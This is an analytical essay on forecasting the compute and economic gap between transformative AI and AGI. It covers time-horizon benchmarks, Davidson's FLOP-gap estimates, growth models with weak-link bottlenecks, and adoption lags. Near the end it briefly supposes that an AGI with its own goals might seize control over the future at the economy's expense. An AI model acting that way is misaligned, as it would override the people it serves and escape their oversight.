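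Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relationship between a task's difficulty and the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This supports the premise that longer projects are harder, but equal steps on a time-horizon chart can't represent equal steps in difficulty.

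The difficulty may level off again for very long projects. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that a project lasting several months requires skills that a week's work doesn't, but that projects lasting several years require much the same skills as those lasting several months. If this also applies to AI, a system that can handle six-month projects may need little improvement to handle longer ones.

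METR's original tasks were too short to test this. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the results at shorter lengths. When METR revised its task collection in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026).

In November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers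 considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take years to confirm. The tasks that models cannot yet do may therefore be difficult because feedback on them is poor or slow, as well as because they are long.

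These tests don't establish how far AI is behind people in judgement. The summary doesn't give a success rate for evaluations designed by people, and some of those would presumably be useless too. METR also tested publicly available models, while Anthropic's recent acceleration came from more capable models that it hadn't released.

AI appears less capable in ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI completes internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

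Part of that discrepancy comes from how METR measures human time. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, but an expert in the particular field may work up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a discrepancy of about three or four times. The remaining difference is evidence that real work is harder than benchmark tasks, which need a clear starting point and a clear measure of success.

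There is less current evidence on how well AI learns new skills from a few examples. In 2022 Cotra argued that many apparent demonstrations of this ability didn't count. A language model could work out from two examples that it should translate English into French, but it already knew both languages, and a bilingual person would also see the pattern at once. She would have been more impressed by a model that had trained on several video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one reasonably well within a few hours. GPT-5 stored no long-term memories in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which points to a related weakness. But developers have since replaced the models in both cases, so neither observation can show that current AI still has the problem.

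Some forecasts about the remaining tasks have already turned out wrong. In 2025 Redwood Research expected that automation might start to speed up AI research substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which looked about four years away. METR found substantial acceleration at Anthropic only a year later. Redwood Research also expected full automation to come long after that milestone, with a median of about two years just to automate research engineering. The early acceleration doesn't contradict this second forecast. If anything, it suggests that AI can have large effects on research sooner, while it still can't do many research tasks.

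### From harder tasks to more compute

Converting difficulty into computation is the least certain part of the argument. The most detailed attempt is Davidson's estimate of the *effective FLOP gap*. This is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the changes to their work needed to use it, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them.

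Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, while AI that could do 50% of tasks might already be transformative. He combines several kinds of evidence from Open Philanthropy's work on biological anchors and from machine learning:

| Evidence | How Davidson converts it into compute | Gap in orders of magnitude |
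| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits of AI at the time | AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 10²⁷ wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks | Under 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train, and crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size | About 5 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times as large might add 120 IQ points, and a model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
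| Difficulty of automating parts of jobs | AI that can readily do 20% of tasks may already need most of the abilities required for the rest | Smaller than otherwise |
| Horizon length | 20% of tasks might need feedback after seconds, while the full range needs feedback after a month | Over 5 |
| Overall | Davidson's judgement | About 4, with a range of 1 to 8 |

The estimate from GPT-2 and GPT-3 assumes two successive 300-fold increases in computation, which together make a 90,000-fold increase, or almost five orders of magnitude. The choice of two is a guess based on what it was like to use the models. Davidson also found that language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less computation than they would need for others. He expected the effective FLOP gap to be larger than that, because the tasks in an economy vary more than those in a set of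 benchmarks.

The brain estimate starts from data suggesting that a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which gives the 120 points. This extrapolates far beyond the differences found among people, and Davidson himself calls it heroic. The step from brain size to training compute is also uncertain. If the computation used over a lifetime of learning grows only in proportion to brain size, a tenfold increase in size raises training compute by one order of magnitude instead of two.

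Brain size is also a poor guide to AI with very uneven abilities. People who are excellent at mathematics usually have at least passable judgement, so a single intelligence score can be informative for them, but an AI that writes good software may be much worse at deciding what software to write. Such an AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks early because of its strengths, then need much more training for the rest. The uneven results on METR's newer tasks are therefore a reason to prefer an estimate above two orders of magnitude.

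The horizon-length estimate may be too high. Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to horizon length, so going from a ten-second horizon to a month-long one raises the estimate by a little over five orders of magnitude. That increase is right only if some tasks require month-long training examples, and developers may be able to avoid those by rewarding intermediate steps.

Recent progress provides a rough check. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons grow about tenfold a year, and estimates of growth in effective compute are similar. Over this period, a tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do has gone with roughly one extra order of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose TAI needs AI that can do eight-hour tasks and AGI needs AI that can do six-month projects, or about 1,000 hours of work. At the recent rate, AGI would need about two orders of magnitude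 more effective compute than TAI.

This figure is probably too low. It is based mostly on tasks with clear answers, and Fithian's results show that the resources needed for a tenfold increase can change. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. Developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't keep raising its share forever.

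Developers can sometimes avoid a larger training run by giving a trained model more time to think. Open Philanthropy's report describes an OpenAI experiment in which having a model generate 100 solutions to a maths problem and select the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times as large. Davidson thinks such methods could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, or perhaps more. However, they depend on recognising a good answer, so they should help less with research strategy or management, where a system may have no reliable way to choose among 100 plans.

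Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude is for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, not the gap between TAI and AGI. AI that can do only 20% may fall well short of transforming the economy. In his model's best-guess scenario, AI that can do half of cognitive tasks needs about 2.3 orders of magnitude less training compute than AI that can do them all. When he compares his results with Cotra's, he assumes that AGI needs just one order of magnitude more than TAI. A forecaster who added all four orders of magnitude to a TAI requirement would probably count much of the difficulty twice.

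### Why the gap may be small or impossible to measure

Even these smaller figures may be too high if firms find it hard to automate only part of a job. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning but few could be automated completely. Using the technology usually meant redesigning jobs. For example, an AI that drafts contracts but doesn't know what the client said last month needs a lawyer to explain the background each time. If the explanation takes as long as writing the contract, the firm gains little.

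If most work is like this, AI won't have large economic effects until it can do nearly all of a job. That makes TAI harder than it first appeared, so a forecaster who accepts this argument should narrow the gap between TAI and AGI by moving the TAI date later and leaving the AGI date unchanged.

The objection is weaker for Cotra's route through AI research. Anthropic's staff already divide their work with AI, and in informal polls they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That figure is far higher than the measured acceleration in Anthropic's progress, so it may reflect how individual tasks feel more than the company's output. Still, AI companies have the expertise and incentive to reorganise their work around the technology, which hospitals and law firms may find much harder.

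The abilities that make up general intelligence may also arrive together. Good AI research requires people to learn unfamiliar ideas, notice mistakes and decide what to try next, and these abilities are useful in almost every profession. A system that could automate most of the research might therefore already be close to AGI. Cotra disagreed in 2022. She expected coding models to take over progressively more complex parts of a researcher's work, perhaps quickly, but not all at once. Davidson put the probability of a sudden jump around human level, equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, at about 6%.

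The difference between coding and judgement in METR's results favours the gradual view, since AI has become very good at some parts of research before others. But the remaining tasks may not become possible one at a time. Choosing a research direction, designing a useful evaluation and managing a long project may all depend on the same missing ability. If so, developers might solve many of these tasks together, and AGI would be closer than a long list of unsolved tasks suggests.

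The missing ability might also require a new idea, in which case the gap couldn't be measured in compute. Davidson assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with enough compute, given two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. In his framework, better algorithms only reduce the amount of compute needed. This allows for some ingenuity, but not for a problem that no amount of compute can solve until someone discovers a different approach. Davidson lists new algorithmic paradigms, high-quality data and training environments among the possible bottlenecks that his model leaves out.

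Judgement is a plausible example. If nobody knows how to reward good research decisions during training, a run a thousand times as large may improve a model's programming but not its judgement. Once somebody finds a method, the extra compute needed might be modest. The delay would then depend on how long the discovery took, and an estimate in orders of magnitude of compute would be misleading both before and after the discovery.

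A forecaster can account for this possibility by assigning a probability that scaling current methods won't be enough. Cotra's model used an 80% chance that 2020 methods, scaled up with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, would produce a transformative model. Anyone who thinks AGI needs abilities that TAI doesn't should assign a lower probability that the same methods would produce AGI.

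## How much automation tenfold growth would take

AI that can do half of all tasks should be easier to build than AGI. But it counts as TAI only if this would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, which many growth economists doubt. If they are right, the compute gap between TAI and AGI may be close to zero.

### Why half the work may not be enough

Economists study this question with task-based models, in which total output depends on many tasks, each done by people or machines. Building a house takes drawings, permits, bricklaying and wiring. Software that produces a thousand drawings a day won't produce a thousand houses a day, because the bricklayers are no faster than before. The extra drawings might still help a little, for example if the architect uses them to find a design that needs fewer bricks.

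The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the frames and wheels of bicycles. When σ is one or above, enough of a single task can raise total output without limit. Growth economists often choose a value between zero and one. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks in this range "weak links", because total output stays finite even if machines do some of them infinitely well.

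If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i*, and the tasks lie on a scale from 0 to 1, total output is

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 y_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses this kind of model to estimate how much partial automation could raise output. Suppose people do every task at first, and AI then takes over a share *x* of them. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−*x*) times as many workers. If output on the automated tasks grows by the same factor, so does total output.

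Output rises further if AI does its tasks in unlimited amounts. Because *ρ* is negative, the terms for those tasks then shrink to zero and only the human tasks limit the total. The rise in output therefore lies between two values:

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \;\le\; \frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}} \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1+1/(-\rho)}$$

Davidson's best guess for *ρ* is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds and makes the exponent 3.

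| Share of tasks AI does | Output if AI only keeps pace | Output if AI labour is unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The example leaves out buildings and machinery, so these multiples are too high for a real economy. That is why 20% automation adds at least 25% here but only about 10% in Davidson's estimate for the world economy, which was based on workers' pay alone.

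### A larger economy and a faster-growing one

The multiples are also one-time rises in the level of output, whereas TAI is about the rate of growth. If AI took over half of all tasks and its labour were unlimited, output would rise eightfold, which could sustain growth of 30% a year for about eight years (ln 8 / ln 1.3). If AI only kept pace with people, output would double, which is less than three years' growth at that rate. Growth would then fall back unless AI took over more tasks.

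Unlimited labour is a strong condition. In Davidson's simulations, companies rarely lack the computing power to replace the people who already do a task, but replacing them is only enough to reach the lower figure. Reaching the upper figure takes far more AI workers than there were human workers.

The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the share of tasks automated. With Davidson's elasticity and unlimited AI labour, the share of tasks that people do must shrink by about 8% a year to sustain 30% growth. With an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, it must shrink by about 17% a year.

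Machines have long been taking over work, but much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means the human share shrank by about 1.7% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula for unlimited machine output then gives growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the actual American rate. Machines took over almost half of all tasks without transforming the growth rate, because the change took 73 years.

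The data behind this estimate are weak. Jones and Tonetti measured automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". But even if they overstated the historical speed of automation or understated it by half, tenfold growth would need automation several times as fast as anything in their record.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

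Nobody has measured the elasticity between AI's tasks and everyone else's, so economists borrow estimates from other settings. Jones and Tonetti start from research on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. One review supports an average elasticity of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures include some switching of tasks from people to machines, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, a value originally from a study of three broad groups of occupations. They also mention estimates above one, at which the weak-link argument would fail.

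Spending on computers also provides evidence about the elasticity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. The fall is what we would expect if computing were useful mainly in combination with scarcer things.

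The share of tasks AI must take over also depends on whether the workers it displaces can do something else. Davidson's formula assumes that they all move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti have a simpler calculation in which the rest of the economy stays as it was. The exponent then falls from 1/(1−σ) to σ/(1−σ), which makes a large difference to the automation needed for an eightfold rise in output:

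| Elasticity of substitution | All displaced workers move to the remaining tasks | No displaced workers move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds (Davidson) | 50% | 65% |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 65% | 88% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 77% | 99% |

As the bottleneck gets stronger, the required automation rises towards 88% in the second column and 100% in the third. The true requirement is presumably somewhere in between, since displaced workers can learn some jobs more easily than others. An accountant, for example, can learn to care for the elderly more easily than to rewire a building. But if tasks complement one another as strongly as Jones and Tonetti think and displaced workers mostly can't move, AI would have to do nearly every task before output rose eightfold, and TAI would be hardly easier to achieve than AGI.

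Jones and Tonetti give the example of automating all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of American GDP, or about half of what workers earn. With an elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by only about 18% if the former office workers stayed idle. If they all took up manual work and were as good at it as the people already doing it, GDP would rise by closer to 50%, which is still less than two years of growth at 30%.

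The estimates of the elasticity all come from changes far smaller than the one in question. Firms might redesign their products and methods to need less of the work people still do, which would raise the long-run elasticity. They might equally find that the last human tasks, such as taking legal responsibility for a decision, have no substitute. Values from 0.3 to two-thirds all seem defensible, so a forecaster shouldn't rely on the result for any one of them.

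### Machines, buildings and robots

A system that can do all cognitive tasks is AGI even if it has no body. The economy also needs machines and buildings, and Davidson's full model assigns them a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold, which would take about seven years at 30% annual growth. If that guess is right, the eightfold rise from automating only half of all tasks would also require more capital.

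A much richer economy would build more capital. Jones and Tonetti assume that annual output is about 40% of the value of the capital stock, that a fifth of output goes into new capital, and that 5% of the old capital wears out each year, so the capital stock grows 3% a year. If AGI raised output sixfold, investing the same fifth would expand the capital stock by 43% a year. Capital would then limit growth only temporarily, and growth could stay above the TAI threshold for as long as AI could do the work in the new factories.

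But the sixfold guess depends on Davidson's weak bottlenecks, since his elasticity gives about that figure if capital accounts for 40% of income. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead, unlimited labour of every kind would raise output by only about half, and capital would grow by 7% a year. People might invest much more than a fifth of output if returns were high enough, and AI might design more productive machines. If neither happened, even an AGI with excellent robots would fall short of tenfold growth.

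Without robots, people have to build and maintain the new factories. Davidson counts the mental part of physical jobs, such as interpreting what a plumber sees, as a cognitive task, so AGI could guide an inexperienced worker through a repair, but the worker would still have to do the manual work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's growth model to physical work and finds that human labour persists if even unlimited computing power can't automate some essential physical task. When computing power is finite, human labour can also persist if automating such a task takes a very large amount of computation.

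Growth-defined TAI may therefore need robots, factories and power stations that AGI doesn't. If those take many years to build, AGI could come before tenfold growth. Whether AGI would also come before AI that *could* cause tenfold growth depends on how much of this equipment the forecaster assumes already exists when imagining AI being used wherever it is profitable.

### The argument over explosive growth

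AI researchers often expect AI to accelerate economic growth dramatically within decades or even years, while many economists expect a much smaller effect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each group takes bottlenecks.

The case for explosive growth starts from the fact that AI workers, unlike human ones, could be manufactured. If AI and machines can do every task, an economy that doubles its output can also double its workforce, and the larger workforce raises output again. If these workers also do research, each worker becomes more productive. Jones and Tonetti list several works that raise this possibility, including a 2021 report by Davidson, a 2023 paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, and Epoch AI's GATE model.

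*GATE* (2025) simulates how computing power, automation and economic growth affect one another. Investment pays for chips and research, the resulting increase in effective compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and makes building capacity quickly more expensive than building it slowly. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. But the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so it can't represent AI mastering office work long before robots can lay bricks. It also assumes that a planner chooses investment for society's benefit, which leaves out much of what might go wrong in a real market.

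The opposing view grew out of work by Aghion, Jones and Jones, who accepted that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their argument as being that growth in practice is limited by whatever is hard to improve. Looking at the years ahead, Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links". In his example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

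Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this view with two simulations, both with an elasticity of 0.3:

- In the first, AI continues the pattern of American private business, where machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the difference is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

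No real economy can have infinite income, but the result means that growth passes 20–30% between 2040 and 2060. So the best-known bottleneck model can produce TAI, though it does so late, when machines already do nearly all the work.

The two simulations differ in how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti calculate an index of this feedback for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth keeps accelerating if the index is above 1 and eventually settles at a constant rate if it is below 1. The index is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. A small change to the assumptions could push the index for private business above 1, but growth would still accelerate very slowly.

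Both simulations base their speed of automation on the past. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects to this. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because AI will take over tasks earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a supporting 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The two sides can therefore agree on the equations and still disagree by decades about when growth will accelerate. The economists have much better evidence on how tasks depend on one another than on how fast AI will take them over, since history contains no comparable technology.

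### Fifteen per cent growth with most work still human

Korinek and colleagues look at a faster transition over a shorter period. Their working paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, simulates the American economy up to 2030. They assume that AI affects only cognitive work, that robots don't improve, and that GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI. Their three scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much productivity rises when they do.

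| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all labour tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | About 120% |
| Part of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
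| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, growth is almost eight times the usual rate, although people still do 70% of the work without AI. Charles Jones, who stresses weak links, co-wrote the paper, and the elasticity it uses is a fairly low 0.5. Growth is high because AI use rises so fast, from about 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, by the paper's estimates, to 30% three and a half years later.

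The result also depends on how easily firms can get more capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21% above its path without AI if capital is scarce, and 43% above if investors supply as much as firms want at the usual return. The larger increase would probably bring growth close to 20%, the bottom of the range for TAI. Physical labour becomes scarce in the meantime. Wages outside cognitive occupations rise 34% above their usual path, while almost 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

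The scenarios aren't meant as predictions and have no probabilities attached. Some assumptions make growth lower than it might be, because research still depends on physical tasks and the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could accelerate each other. As a result, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030 even in the extreme case, and an explosion like the one in Davidson and colleagues' model can't occur. Other assumptions are generous, such as businesses starting to use AI for new work much faster than they adopted most earlier technologies.

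Growth of 15% also couldn't last long under these conditions. Cognitive occupations account for only 62% of employment, so AI would run out of new tasks to automate, and the simulation stops in 2030 largely because it has no robots to do the rest. Cotra's definition of TAI doesn't include how long tenfold growth has to continue. If a single year is enough, a rapid wave of automation might qualify while people still did more than half of the work. Eight years of 30% growth would require automating between 50% and 77% of tasks, even if every displaced worker found other work. Sixteen years would require output to rise about 64-fold, which would mean automating 75% to 95% of tasks.

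## Delay between capability and growth

Even an AI able to raise growth tenfold would change little until people put it to work. Some forecasters therefore expect AGI to affect growth only years or decades after it arrives. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out the steps behind this view. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and firms choose to use those products. Organisations and lawmakers then adapt their procedures, structures and rules. A compute-based forecast estimates only when the invention will happen.

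### The missing link in Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett's forecast shows how easy it is to skip the later steps. He counted AI as transformative once any one of these had happened:

- World output was more than 30% above its previous yearly peak.
- World consumption of primary energy was more than 30% above its previous yearly peak.
- Fewer than one billion biological humans remained alive.

He then used a model of when there would be enough computing power to train an AGI to estimate when these events would happen. A commenter objected that the forecast had "a giant missing link", the odds that training an AGI would lead to any of the three events. Barnett seemed to treat that step as certain, but the commenter expected the first AGI to be very expensive and very uneven, so it might need years or decades of improvement before output or energy use rose by 30% in a year.

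Barnett agreed that he had neglected to discuss this delay, but he had deliberately given his probability distribution a long tail to allow for high costs, regulation, fine-tuning and safety evaluation. This is only a partial answer, because a long tail makes very late dates more likely but leaves the earliest dates roughly where they were, whereas a five-year lag would push back every date by five years.

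The objection doesn't apply to every compute-based model. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also treats TAI as achieved once effective compute exceeds the training requirement. But, as the research group Convergence Analysis notes, Epoch AI defines TAI as AI that would bring a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution "if deployed widely". The definition assumes deployment, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

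Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, revised the inputs to Bio Anchors and got a median of 2036 for when the compute to train TAI would be available. He guessed that it could take up to four more years for someone to engineer and train the model and for it to transform the economy. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier, but for AGI rather than TAI. He described himself as "mostly confused about TAI" because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy, which better estimates of the training requirement wouldn't have resolved.

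### Reasons for a delay

Barnett thought TAI was unlikely to be too expensive to run. A system that matched Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would have used far more computation than the language models of the time, but would still have cost about as much as a human worker. Barnett also argued that desk work might require only the equivalent of the cerebral cortex, which would cut the cost to about a fifth, and that the brain may be two to ten times larger than necessary. If both arguments are right, the cost would fall by a factor of 10 to 50.

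He added that the compute needed to run a model should grow about half as fast as the compute needed to train it, measured in orders of magnitude. If AGI took 100 times as much compute to train as TAI, it would then need about ten times as much to produce each word.

An AI system with a low price per word can still be expensive per finished project. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey in which about one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. The price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but the amount companies process has grown faster than the price has fallen.

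**Redesign of work.** Firms often need years or even decades to reorganise before they get the full benefit of a transformative technology, according to *AI and the Economy* (2026). An insurer gains little from an AI that assesses a claim in a minute if a manager still approves claims once a week. The usual historical example is electricity, which produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026).

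**Regulation.** Some medical AI systems match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that such systems often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. Firms in other industries may also delay using AI until they know who is liable for its mistakes.

**Physical capital.** Sustained growth requires more machines and buildings, which take time to build. Barnett's energy threshold is an extreme case, because people or robots would have to build the power stations and fuel supply for a 30% rise in energy consumption, along with the equipment to use that energy.

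The owners of an AGI might use it to gain influence rather than to raise economic output. For example, they might use it to win a war or advise a government, and keep it out of the rest of the economy. An AGI with its own goals might try to secure control over the future first, even if that destroyed most of the economy. In these cases growth might never come, so a forecaster should give some probability to "never" as well as estimating a lag in years.

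Slow adoption can also prevent tenfold growth altogether. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models adoption as an S-shaped curve:

$$d(t) = \frac{\bar{d}}{1 + e^{-\kappa (t - t_0)}}$$

Here *d*(*t*) is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated, *d̄* is the maximum share they will reach, *κ* is the speed of adoption and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time when adoption is fastest. Going from 10% to 90% of the maximum takes about 4.4/*κ* years.

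Output growing 30% a year rises about eightfold in eight years. If the same rise took 40 years, growth would be only about 5% a year, well below the TAI threshold. So if Narayanan is right that the effects will take decades, even a very large total effect might never meet a definition based on realised growth.

### What firms have done so far

The most useful data on adoption come from the U.S. Census Bureau, which surveys a sample of 1.2 million businesses in rotation, about 200,000 every two weeks, and asks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now covers any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), so the earlier and later figures aren't comparable.

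Under the broader question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was around 40% in October. The Bureau then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and the share for all businesses was 25.0% on 1 November.

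These figures don't show how much work AI does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses more detailed survey questions from the winter of 2025–26. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. AI had led to job cuts at 2% of firms. The firms also expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which is almost exactly what happened. That suggests businesses were following plans to adopt AI gradually.

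McKinsey's survey of 1,719 respondents in May and June 2026 covers larger organisations and includes a question about profit. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% reported scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Eighty per cent of respondents thought AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as the year before.

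Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at the 6% of respondents who reported the largest gains. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the argument about reorganisation, but the group contained only 92 people, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells advice on such changes.

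Executives elsewhere report even less effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year.

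National statistics show nothing close to tenfold growth. Output per hour in American business rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed to that improvement, but the period began three years before ChatGPT appeared.

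All this is strong evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about how long AGI would take to do so. There may be an adoption lag, with firms slow to use what AI can already do, or AI may not yet be able to do enough of their work. The surveys can't separate these explanations. Firms might also be much quicker to adopt a system that can do a whole job than one that needs constant supervision.

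### How AI could speed up its own adoption

Reorganising a company is mostly cognitive work, and an AGI could do it. It could connect itself to a firm's software, rewrite procedures, train the staff and prepare regulatory applications. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies built around AI, which would have no old procedures to replace.

The ability to copy AI systems shortens the delay between capability and growth. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* pointed out that teaching a skill to many people takes a long time, but developers need to teach it to an AI only once for every copy to have it. The commenter still expected some lag and was sympathetic to the article's view that it would probably exceed a year.

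Convergence Analysis argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about AGI agents, since the pace of change would depend on what the agents wanted and were able to do. Change could be very fast, but agents that wanted influence might have little reason to produce economic growth.

Some evidence suggests that adoption can be quick where the technology fits existing work. AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, programmers could add them to tools they already used and did not need a regulator's approval.

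Laws and construction are harder to speed up. An AGI could write an application for a new medical device in minutes, but the regulator might still require a two-year trial. It could design a power station but would need workers or robots to build it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but accepts their point that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. The lag before growth across the whole economy therefore seems longer than zero, but it is probably shorter than the decades electricity took, because AGI can do much of the work of its own adoption.

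### Where to add the lag

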